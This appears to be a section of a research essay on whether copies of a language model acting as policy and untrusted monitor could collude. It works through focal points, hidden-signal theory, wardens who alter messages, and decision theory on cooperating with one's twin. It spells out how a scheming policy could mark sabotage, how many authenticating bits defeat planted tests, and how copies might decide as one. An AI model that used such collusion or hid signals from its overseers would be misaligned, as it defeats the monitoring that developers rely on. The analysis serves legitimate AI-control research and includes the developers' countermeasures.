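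This is bad news for a developer worried about copies. Two copies with the same hidden goal don't care which mark they use, so they have no reason to disagree about it, even if one of them runs most of the risk. Two models with different goals, like the AIs that want staples and paperclips, should often fail to agree without talking. Uncertainty helps the developer, though, because players who didn't know each other's payoffs followed the cue on the board less often, and a monitor can't be certain what its copy wants.

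### The chance of a match

The coordination index measures how well a group of players agrees. It is the chance that two players drawn at random made the same choice. If n players answer, and m₁ of them choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, the index is

[m₁(m₁ − 1) + m₂(m₂ − 1) + …] / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose 10 players split 6, 3 and 1 among three options. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first and a second player. In 6 × 5 = 30 of these, both chose the first option, and in 3 × 2 = 6, both chose the second. The player who chose the third option has nobody to match. The index is (30 + 6)/90 = 0.4.

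Random choice among three options would give about 0.33, so these players did only slightly better than chance. To compare questions with different numbers of options, researchers multiply the index by the number of options. Random choice then always scores about 1, and perfect agreement scores the number of options. The 10 players score 1.2 out of a possible 3.

### Models and people on the same questions

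Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used this normalised index in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, which compares more than 20 models with people. They took their questions from Bardsley and colleagues, who had tested around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham with 14 questions in each city. The options in one question are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening.

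Each question came in three versions with different instructions. Under "pick", players chose an option. Under "guess", they guessed a partner's choice. Under "coordinate", both partners earned points only if they chose the same option. The prompts for the last two identified the partner as another language model. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

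The main comparison pooled seven models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss series. The group matched better than people did under the "pick" instruction. Under the other two instructions, it did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Models from the same family coordinated substantially better because their answers varied less. The table shows normalised scores for people, three pooled Llama models and two pooled Qwen models.

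| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues are inconsistent about Nottingham. They write that people beat single model families under "guess" and "coordinate", but by these scores Llama beat people under both, and Qwen lost narrowly under one.

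The members of a family are different versions of a model, so two copies of the same version should, on average, match at least as often as two members of the family. They still won't always match, because models usually generate text with some randomness. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, two copies of it will agree only half the time. Aharon and colleagues make the general point in an appendix that players who share a sense of what stands out still need a common way to break ties.

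In Nottingham, the mixed group failed mostly on questions that depended on what people find obvious. Asked to choose between winning champagne, chocolate, money, nothing and a trophy, people who were trying to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. When asked about times of the week, people chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. After a prompt told the models to think about what someone from Nottingham would like, nearly all of them chose Saturday night and their score rose to 4.74.

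Conflicting interests may hinder coordination less among models than among people. In another test, players assigned discs on a board to one side or the other and lost points whenever they disagreed. Two students together earned about 51 points on average, and a student paired with a language model earned about 61. The larger GPT-oss model played much like a program designed to be cooperative and left few discs in dispute.

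### Reasoning or shared habit

A 2025 experiment, *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, each from a different company. The models answered 75 short prompts, such as "An island", and each earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer. GPT-5 did best, averaging 1.84 matches per prompt out of a possible 4, and Gemini did worst, averaging 1.64. The average coordination index works out at 0.43, about the same as for the 10 players above, but these models could write any answer.

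All five models chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. Four chose Springfield as a minor American town. They agreed less on other prompts. Grok named itself when asked for an AI model, and it answered "llama" when asked for an animal, while the others chose dogs and cats.

A commenter objected that this was shared bias rather than coordination, because the models were repeating common patterns without thinking about each other. The experimenter disagreed and quoted Claude's written reasoning, which described the task as finding a "Schelling point" although the instructions never used the term. The experimenter also suggested a baseline to help settle the question, with models answering the same prompts without being told about the game.

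The "pick" instruction provides such a baseline, though for other models and questions. In Nottingham, people scored 1.20 when they picked for themselves and 2.18 when they tried to coordinate. Llama went from 2.21 to 2.50, and Qwen from 1.99 to 2.14. So most of the models' agreement was already present when they weren't asked to coordinate. On the question about prizes, the models did slightly worse when they tried to coordinate than when they picked. This supports the commenter, at least for these models. Claude's reasoning shows that it understood the game, but not that this helped it match the others.

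Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models and found no clear improvement in coordination at higher settings, and sometimes worse results. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then used an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list, which works only if the partner sees the list in the same order. Models also chose answers for clever but not very useful reasons. Given a list of years, many chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. With the hint about Nottingham, the larger GPT-oss model at its highest setting often chose 1978, when the local football club won the league. People tended to choose 2000.

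GPT-oss dates from 2025, so this result may not hold for current models. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in two-player games, telling each one that the other player was running the same model. They scored play on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium used as the benchmark for uncoordinated play and 1 is the best joint result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of seven kinds of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. These scores show that strong models can coordinate well with their copies in a single round without communicating. Because every model was told that its partner was a copy, the scores can't show how much that knowledge helped.

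The study also tested 11 smaller models with downloadable weights. Most beat the benchmark when the goal was for both players to choose the same action. When the players had to choose different actions, several scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Copies that reason similarly tend to make the same choice even when they need to make different ones.

### From matching to colluding

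Choosing the same number requires much less than agreeing on a purpose. In nearly all of these games, the players learned from the rules that they had a partner and what a match was worth. Schelling claimed that people can often coordinate "if each knows that the other is trying to do the same". A policy that hides a flaw in its code has to assume that the monitor shares its goal, has thought of the same scheme and is looking for a mark. Matching answers are no evidence of this, because two copies would both choose 7 whether both were honest or one was scheming.

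A shared habit is also a poor signal. If a model names its variables a certain way by default, the monitor will see the same names in its copy's honest work, and in any planted test that the developer wrote with the same model. The copies need a signal that the policy would give only when misbehaving and that the monitor would recognise as deliberate. Finding one resembles the "coordinate" task more than the "pick" task, and the models' advantage over people was much smaller when they had to coordinate.

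In the earlier game, misconduct benefited the policy only if the monitor's chance of staying silent was above 50%, or above 90% with the heavier penalty. These thresholds give a rough idea of how reliable the match would have to be. On a question with five options, Llama's Nottingham score of 2.50 corresponds to a match rate of exactly 50%.

But a policy can wait for a case in which one option clearly stands out, rather than act on an average question. When Aharon and colleagues told models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models chose Ontario almost every time and scored 4.96 out of 5 under "pick", a match rate of 99%. With the same instruction, they scored 4.75 (95%) under "guess" but only 2.86 (57%) under "coordinate". The policy would also have to judge correctly which cases are easy.

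The smaller models' trouble with choosing different actions matters less for collusion between a policy and a monitor. The two have to act differently, but the developer has already assigned them different roles, so they don't have to decide who does what. Collusion among several monitors may be harder. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games with four to six players in two teams, and when each player had three possible actions, almost all the smaller models fell below the benchmark in most kinds of game. They didn't test Gemini or GPT-5.6 in teams because of the cost.

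In experiments like these, both players also see the same question, whereas a policy and its monitor have different prompts and jobs. Small changes in the available information can change the focal point. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most chose $10 and $15, in proportion to their incomes. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people divided the tax equally instead. A developer might disrupt a mark in the same way, by varying the irrelevant details each copy sees.

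The developer can also look for the mark directly. A focal point that is obvious to two copies of a model should be obvious to a third, and the developer can run as many copies as it likes. Suppose a model choosing a mark picks one option 60% of the time, another 30% and a third 10%. Two new copies would choose the same mark 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). A developer who asked the model a few hundred times would learn all three options and could put them in planted tests. If there were ten tests for every real case and half of the tests carried the policy's mark, a monitor that saw the mark would put the probability of a test at 5/6 (0.83). With the payoffs used before, the monitor stays silent only if that probability is below 0.45, so it would report.

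The developer has to query the model to learn which answers it will choose, because human intuition predicts them poorly. When Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers on the Nottingham coordination task with those of the larger GPT-oss model, the normalised coordination index was 0.87 lower than for people alone.

A scheming model could defeat this defense by recognising the question as an attempt to find its mark and naming a different one. The developer would then have to observe what the model does when it believes the situation is real, which is as difficult as writing a convincing planted test.

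A policy also has an advantage over most players in these experiments, because its partner reads what it writes. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which two players had to match but preferred different outcomes. Without communication, the pair reached the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time. When the first player could send one non-binding message, they reached it 96% of the time.

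## Hidden signals and the shared code they need

A policy can always send its monitor a message, because the monitor has to read the policy's work. The developer can read that work too, so the message has to mean something to the monitor and look ordinary to everyone else. Hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one is called steganography, and cryptographers had worked out much of its theory before it became a concern with language models.

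### Two prisoners and a warden

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, set out the standard version of the problem in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will punish them if he finds anything in code, so they have to hide the plan in ordinary-looking letters. The warden lets them write because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged letter. The prisoners expect this and want a way to check that a letter is genuine.

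*On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) reports that the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their locations. Each side needed to know whether the other's equipment could secretly send more information than the treaty allowed.

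Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that when a message carries extra bits to prove it is genuine, the sender can give up some of them to make room for hidden ones. With 16 extra bits, a forger who guesses succeeds once in 65,536 tries. If the sender uses one of those bits to hide a yes or a no, the forger succeeds once in 32,768 tries, and the visible message stays the same.

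In untrusted monitoring, the policy is the prisoner who writes, the monitor is the prisoner who reads, and the developer is the warden. Planted tests are the forged letters. Forgery can be effective. In 1586, the English secret police broke the cipher of Mary, Queen of Scots, and added a postscript to one of her letters, asking the chief conspirator for the names of the six men who were to kill Elizabeth I. Anderson and Petitcolas report that the police got the names this way.

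So a scheming monitor needs proof that the misconduct in front of it is real. Suppose the policy's mark contains k bits that a planted test would match only by luck, so that a fraction 1/2ᵏ of tests carry it. With ten tests for every real case and the payoffs used earlier, four bits are enough to keep the monitor silent when the reward for reporting is 1, and five when the reward is 5. If the developer doubles the number of tests, the copies need only one more bit. Schroeder de Witt (2026) similarly argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that overseers can no longer detect secret communication between agents by posing as collaborators once the agents can authenticate their messages.

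The same note argues that limiting how much agents can send may not limit the harm they do. It builds on a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson about a program that handles a customer's confidential data and then bills the customer. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. The traditional advice is to narrow such a channel if nobody can close it. But a sender that picks what to leak can use a single bit to reveal the most damaging fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. Untrusted monitoring is close to this extreme case, because the signal to the monitor only has to convey whether the misconduct is real.

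### How well hidden is a message?

A passive warden only reads the letters and raises the alarm if something looks wrong, while an active warden may also change them. The cryptographer Christian Cachin devised a measure of how well a message is hidden from a passive warden.

Let C(x) be the probability that an innocent prisoner writes a particular letter x, and S(x) the probability that a prisoner with something to hide writes it. The relative entropy between innocent and message-bearing letters is

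D = Σ C(x) log₂[C(x) / S(x)],

where the sum runs over every letter an innocent prisoner might write. It is zero if the two kinds of letter have exactly the same probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. Cachin calls the hiding ε-secure if D is at most ε.

This limits what any warden can achieve, however clever. Let α be the share of innocent letters that set off a false alarm, and β the share of message-bearing letters that the warden misses. No test can separate the two kinds of letter better than their probabilities allow, which gives

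α log₂[α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂[(1 − α) / β] ≤ ε.

If the warden never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the formula reduces to log₂(1/β) ≤ ε. He therefore misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), or about 0.93 when ε is 0.1. Suppose, for example, that a prisoner's letters with hidden messages look ordinary, except that 6.7% of them contain a phrase no innocent person would write. That gives an ε of 0.1, and a warden who looks for the phrase catches only that 6.7%. He can do slightly better by tolerating some false alarms. If he wrongly flags 5% of innocent letters, he can catch at most about 17% of those with hidden messages.

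The guarantee weakens as the prisoners write more. If their letters are independent, the relative entropies add up, so 30 letters with an ε of 0.1 each have a total relative entropy of 3. The chance that all 30 get past a warden who makes no false accusations could be as low as 12.5%.

This is less of a risk for a policy that rarely signals. Suppose a mark appears by accident in 1% of the policy's ordinary actions, and the policy misbehaves once in 10,000 actions and marks every case. A million actions would contain about 10,000 marks if the policy were honest and about 10,099 if it were scheming. The count would typically vary by about 100 by chance, so a developer who only counted marks would probably notice nothing.

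Cachin's measure also requires knowing what innocent text looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that this requirement is circular for the written reasoning of language models, because a developer would have to know which samples contain hidden messages before collecting innocent ones. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models, so samples from one model may be a poor guide to another.

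Their alternative is to judge a text by its effects. The "steganographic gap" is the difference between how much the text helps the suspected recipient with a task and how much it helps a trusted reader of similar ability that lacks the code. If a text raises the recipient's accuracy from 50% to 80% and the trusted reader's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points. When the monitor and the model it watches are copies of each other, a suitable trusted reader is hard to find. A third copy has the right ability but probably has the code too, while a weaker model might get less out of the text because it is weaker.

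### The key the prisoners already have

The classical theory assumes that the prisoners have a secret key, which, in Anderson and Petitcolas's words, they have "somehow managed to share". Their safety has to rest on this key because cryptographers normally assume that an opponent knows the method. The key might specify which words in a letter matter and what they stand for. Two copies of a model that have never communicated have had no chance to agree on a key.

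Some later work does not need a shared secret. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) notes that a message can escape detection without a key if it already looks like random noise. Anderson and Petitcolas showed that the prisoners can also use public-key cryptography, in which the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another for decrypting them. *Public-Key Steganography* gave the first such protocols with security proofs, and a provably secure way for the prisoners to agree on a new secret key while being watched.

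These results show that the two sides don't have to agree on a secret in advance, but they still have to use the same method. The writer also has to get the public key from the reader, which is impossible if the reader is a monitor that can't reply.

The copies must then rely on focal points to agree on every part of the code, including where the signal goes, what form it takes and when it counts. If a code involves five such choices and the copies match on each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, they agree on the whole code only 33% of the time. They would need to match on each choice 87% of the time to reach the 50% that made misconduct worthwhile in the earlier game, and 98% of the time to reach the 90% needed under the heavier penalty.

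### Do shared weights count as a secret?

One reply is that copies of a model already share a key. Their weights, the numbers set by training, are identical, so any obscure association that one copy makes is available to the other. Schroeder de Witt describes shared salience, the tendency to find the same things notable, as a ready-made codebook that lets copies know what a signal is about without the signal having to specify it. Experiments so far suggest that language models have some ability to hide messages, and *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found signs that models of similar design can partly work out each other's codes.

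One objection to treating shared weights as a secret key is that the developer has them too. In the classical theory, the warden lacks the key. Without such a key, Craver, Li and Yu write in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, the warden may have "full knowledge of the coding method". The developer can question a third copy about the code, as with focal points. The developer also has access to the other things the copies share, such as parts of their prompts and the policy's output.

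The difference matters because a private key can keep messages hidden even from a warden who sends the recipient letters of his own choosing and learns how the recipient interprets each one, as Backes and Cachin prove in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*. The proof depends on the warden not seeing the recipient's key, and a monitor that its developer can copy at will has no obvious place to keep one.

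Schroeder de Witt partly defends the first view. When agents learn to cooperate, many conventions usually work equally well, and which one they adopt depends on accidents of training. So an observer who can't rerun the training generally can't predict or reproduce the convention. This is a serious problem for an outside auditor, but less so for the developer, who already has the trained model.

The developer can't simply look up the code in the weights. Schroeder de Witt notes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, finds a hidden channel only if the features involved make sense to people, and that deliberate obfuscation can defeat it. A third copy may also recognise the test and hide what it knows. Shared weights still protect the code less well than a key would, because the developer could learn the code from a copy that didn't recognise the test.

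### A warden who alters the letters

An active warden can destroy a hidden message without finding it. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford observe in *Provably Secure Steganography* that if he can replace every letter with a fresh one on the same subject, he destroys all the hidden information, because what arrives no longer depends on what the prisoner chose.

Usually the warden has less freedom, and Hopper and colleagues calculate how much can then get through. Let δ be the largest share of innocent letters that the warden could turn into the same text. No general-purpose scheme can reliably carry more than log₂(1/δ) bits per letter, because the reader can't distinguish between signals that the warden has merged. The limit is two bits if he can make a quarter of all letters identical, and one bit if he can make half of them identical. At two bits per letter, the four-bit mark from the earlier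 example would need at least two letters.

Small alterations do the most damage when the prisoners have no key. People who send messages over a noisy line normally use only a few very different signals, so that a garbled signal still resembles the right one. Prisoners whose signals must look random can't do this openly, because a warden would notice how few patterns they used. They have to use all the patterns, including those that one or two changes would turn into a different message. Craver and colleagues found that most transmissions in such a system have one or two fragile bits.

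Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, proved that the number of errors needed to destroy a message hidden without a shared key grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text that hides it. If 100 errors are enough in a text of 10,000 bits, about 1,000 are enough in a text of a million bits, so the warden has to change only 0.1% of the text instead of 1%. Spreading the message over a longer text therefore makes it easier to destroy, even if the warden makes his changes at random. The law doesn't apply to prisoners who already share a key, because they can disguise their error correction. Copies of a model that have only a guessable convention may therefore be much easier to disrupt than prisoners who share a key.

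Altering a message to destroy hidden signals can also damage its visible meaning. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a wartime censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram and drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" That change preserved the visible meaning, but others would not. *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk, Fisk and colleagues, 2003) uses the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of accuracy that users still find acceptable but that destroys hidden signals. Internet traffic follows strict written rules, so a warden can determine exactly which details it can safely change and can close some hidden channels completely. Pictures have no such rules, so the limit on changes is what people notice.

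Only some parts of a policy's work can be rewritten without changing their meaning. Variable names usually don't affect what a program does, so a developer can change them freely. Developers can also reword any text a model writes as a safeguard, but rewording the explanation that comes with the code may change its meaning. A signal can also lie in the substance of the work, such as which of several possible flaws the policy introduces, and the developer can't remove that signal without changing what the monitor is supposed to judge. For example, if a rewrite of the billing code happened to restore the missing check on who owns an invoice, an honest monitor would approve the code and never learn what the policy had done.

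## Whether copies of one model decide as one

Even if a developer removes every hidden signal from a policy's work, the policy and a monitor that is a copy of it still think the same way. The argument that they would collude relies partly on this similarity. Whether the similarity gives a copy a reason to collude is part of an old dispute about how to decide when facing a copy of oneself. It also depends on what language models do when they believe they are facing copies of themselves.

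### A dilemma against a twin

In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies review each other's code. Each gets 3 if both keep quiet and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Game theory predicts that both will report.

Now suppose the copies have the same weights, the same prompt and no randomness in their answers. They will then make the same choice, so only two outcomes are possible. For a copy that compares them, the payoff is 3 if both keep quiet and 1 if both report.

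Under causal decision theory, this comparison is irrelevant because a choice should be judged only by its effects, and one twin's choice doesn't affect the other's. Reporting earns more points whatever the other twin does. A causal reasoner can accept that pairs who stay quiet score higher than pairs who report, and still reply that each quiet twin would have earned 2 more points by reporting.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its choice is evidence of. Each twin's choice is strong evidence that its partner is choosing the same, and the twins do better if both keep quiet than if both report, so each should keep quiet. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" leads to the same answer through symmetry. Two equally good reasoners with the same problem will reach the same conclusion, so each should choose the option that is best if both choose it.

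In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note that people have often treated this reasoning as a philosophical curiosity with little relevance to human beings or companies. It is more relevant to AI agents because they may use the same model to decide. Kundu and colleagues don't try to settle which theory is right. For developers, too, the practical issue is which theory a model follows.

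### How alike the copies need to be

Copies of a model are rarely exactly alike in practice, because they usually have different prompts and some randomness in their answers. Let s be the chance that a copy's partner makes the same choice because it reasons the same way. The value of keeping quiet then depends on what the partner does when it doesn't reason the same way.

| If the partner doesn't follow, it | Keeping quiet is worth | Reporting is worth | Keeping quiet is better if s is above |
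|---|---|---|---|
| reports | 3s | 1 | 1/3 |
| keeps quiet | 3 | 5 − 4s | 1/2 |
| does the opposite | 3s | 5 − 4s | 5/7 |

Kundu and colleagues read language models' reasoning about a similar game and found that the models usually assumed a partner that didn't follow would defect. A few assumed it would do the opposite.

Kundu and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs. Both players start with the same strategy x. Each asks whether it would gain by changing to another strategy x′, if its partner makes the same change with probability b and otherwise carries on as before. They call b the similarity. With u(x, y) as a player's average payoff when it plays x and its partner plays y, the pair is in a similarity equilibrium if, for every alternative x′,

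u(x, x) ≥ b·u(x′, x′) + (1 − b)·u(x′, x).

When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, a player that changes its strategy always changes its partner's too, so only the best joint strategy is stable.

Suppose both copies in the review game stay silent, so each gets 3. A copy that switches to reporting gets 1 with probability b and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 − 4b. This is no more than 3 when b is at least 1/2, so mutual silence is stable in that range. If both copies report, each gets 1. A copy that switches to silence gets 3 with probability b and 0 otherwise, which averages 3b. This is no more than 1 when b is at most 1/3, so mutual reporting is stable in that range. When b is between 1/3 and 1/2, neither is stable.

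These cut-offs assume that a copy switches completely. The full definition also lets a copy switch some of the time, which is harder to deter. At a similarity of 1/2, a copy that starts reporting one time in ten averages 3.045, slightly more than the 3 it gets from mutual silence, because the two copies rarely report at the same time. When partial switches are possible, mutual silence is stable only at a similarity of 2/3 or more, and mutual reporting only at 1/4 or less. Between those values, the copies settle on keeping quiet with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b), where b is the similarity. At a similarity of 1/2, that probability is 2/3.

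The rate at which two copies give the same answer can be a very poor estimate of b. Suppose a model chooses purely at random in this game, with a known 60% chance of keeping quiet. Two copies of it match 52% of the time, but one copy's choice is no evidence about the other's. The average payoff is 1.8 for keeping quiet and 3.4 for reporting, so even an evidential reasoner would report.

Now suppose the model doesn't know its own tendencies, and thinks it equally likely that it keeps quiet 95% of the time or 5% of the time. A copy that chooses silence then has strong evidence that the model usually keeps quiet, which makes the probability that its partner will also keep quiet about 90%. Silence has an expected value of 2.7, compared with 1.4 for reporting. The evidential argument for collusion therefore works best on a model that can't already predict what it will do.

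### Copies that want the same thing

The analysis so far assumes that each copy cares only about its own payoff. Two copies of a model can have identical instructions and still be rivals, because "maximise your own score" refers to a different score in each copy. Other goals refer to the same outcome in both. For example, if both copies want a particular flaw to stay in the software, neither cares which one gets the credit.

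Suppose each copy in the review game wants to maximize the total of the two payoffs. The total is 6 if both keep quiet, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Keeping quiet is now better whatever the other copy does. This removes the dilemma, so even a causal reasoner would keep quiet, however differently its partner reasons.

In between, a copy might value its partner's payoff at some fraction w of its own. If the partner keeps quiet, silence is worth 3 + 3w and reporting is worth 5, so silence is better when w is above 2/3. If the partner reports, silence is worth 5w and reporting is worth 1 + w, so silence is better when w is above 1/4. These are the same cut-offs that similarity produced when partial switches were possible. A selfish copy with a similarity of 0.7 to its partner would keep quiet, and so would an unrelated copy with a w of 0.7.

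An experimenter can't tell these two copies apart from their choices alone, but a reward for reporting may persuade only the selfish one. Duclaux and colleagues mention a recent incident in which AI agents ended their own runs to get information for others, which would seem irrational if each agent cared only about itself.

Kundu and colleagues prove a general version of this point for two-player symmetric games in which both players always receive the same payoff. The best strategy that both can adopt is an equilibrium at every level of similarity, including zero. So copies with a shared goal don't have to think alike for collusion to be stable. They may still need to think alike to reach it, because outcomes that are worse for them can also be stable, such as the policy behaving and the monitor reporting.

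### What models do when they are told they are alike

Recent models nearly always defect in a single round when nothing suggests that their partner resembles them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their own points in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose the selfish action almost every time, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The only exception was GPT-4o, from 2024, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

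One of the four games gave the players different roles, which makes it a closer match for a policy and its monitor. An investor decides whether to trust a partner with money, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and both get 4 if neither does. If the investor invests and the partner keeps everything, the investor gets 0 and the partner gets 20. A policy that misbehaves in front of a monitor takes a risk similar to the investor's. The modern models defected in both roles.

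Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation rational for selfish players. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation, the models' average payoff was 0.07 without them. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator, and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts to pay each other. A monitor and a policy would normally have no mediator or way to enforce a contract, but they may well meet repeatedly.

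Defection is also less universal over several rounds. Affonso (2026) had 25 models play a ten-round dilemma with the same payoffs as the review game in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, when its partner could no longer punish it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. Affonso found that which developer made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model will treat its copy the way an older model treated its own.

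Kundu and colleagues tested how models act when told that their partner resembles them. Nine models played a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and its partner got 0. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They also told it that both agents were independently maximising their own points and could see the score. Each model made each decision ten times.

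With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When given a similarity score, six models went from full defection at 0% to full cooperation at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The six were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-4o chose more or less at random whatever the score.

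The two exceptions among the modern models were GPT-5.4 mini, which defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. Their written reasoning shows how similarity can also support defection. At 100%, both models argued that defection is the dominant action, that an identical reasoner will see this too, and that both players will therefore defect. They used the similarity to predict their partner's choice, but not as a reason to change their own. This is the causal position, under which exact copies do choose alike and both report.

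The six models that cooperated seem to have done so for selfish reasons. Kundu and colleagues had another model categorize the written justifications. Self-interest was common at all scores, while concern for the two players' joint welfare hardly appeared. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, up to 96% of answers. This is evidence that the models cooperated through correlated choice rather than to help their partner.

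The models' behavior also followed the calculated equilibrium fairly closely. In this game, the similarity equilibrium changes from defection to cooperation at exactly 1/2. When Kundu and colleagues raised the benefits of cooperation enough to lower that point to 1/5 or 1/10, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10% to 30%. Gemini also switched more sharply when it reasoned for longer. But when the wording changed from "80% similar" to "20% different", Gemma cooperated only at 0% different.

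Adding a third player made cooperation much harder. In a game about contributing to a common fund, where cooperation in theory requires the same similarity of 1/2, DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Only Gemini still cooperated at high rates. If each of two partners independently follows a player's choice with probability 0.5, both do so only a quarter of the time. The results give some support to Drexler's view that adding systems makes collusion harder, even when each pair is fairly similar.

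### Shared identity or shared reasoning

In these tests, the similarity score was only a number in the prompt. To check whether its source affected the models' choices, Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it was based on a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or exam questions. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores supposedly based on coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone makes decisions. DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

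Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated to some extent even when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to being told they are alike, but not that they can judge whether they are.

Models tended to overestimate their similarity when they judged it themselves. On a set of very hard exam questions, pairs of models often gave different answers. When Kundu and colleagues gave them this low agreement as a similarity score, the models earned an average of 1.02 in the dilemma, barely above the 1 for mutual defection. The average rose to 1.62 when each model instead judged the similarity after reading the other's answers and reasoning. A monitor may read the policy's reasoning along with its actions, which could lead it to overestimate how similar the policy is to itself.

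Models don't have to be given a number for how similar they are. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) let models infer their similarity from records of earlier games, played either against each other or against the same third players. Their paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, criticises classical game theory for assuming "decoupled agency", in which players treat their decisions as independent.

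Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tried a more direct test with a repeated game about a common fund. Models contributed different amounts depending on whether they were told they were playing "another AI agent" or themselves. This difference may reflect how models expect a copy to behave rather than a preference for their own kind. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, separated identity from expected behavior and found that, across seven frontier models, a stranger that would reach the same conclusion received as much cooperation as a copy that would.

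If that result also applies to oversight, using another developer's model as the monitor protects less than it seems to. A model that predicted the monitor would reason as it does would have the same incentive to cooperate with it as with a copy of itself. Also, a copy is no more reliable a partner in collusion than another developer's model if its prompt or training makes it reason differently.

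Kundu and colleagues mostly tested small or inexpensive versions of models, so larger ones may behave differently. They cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to evidential decision theory. A 2025 study had found the same trend. Expressing such an attitude is very different from acting on it against a developer, but the trend gives some reason to doubt that better models will reason causally and report their copies.

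### Programs that read each other

A causal reasoner can also cooperate with its double if each can inspect the other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program to act for them, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

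The simplest example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the review game, two CliqueBots would each get 3. A player who switched to any other program would get at most 1, because the other player's CliqueBot would defect, so the pair is stable. Neither player has to treat their own choice as evidence of the other's, because changing one's program causes the other program to act differently, and causal decision theory counts that effect.

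CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects if the other program differs from it by a single character. A policy and a monitor have the same weights but different prompts, so they would fail its test. Kundu and colleagues similarly note that two AI agents are exactly the same only if their prompts match as well as their models.

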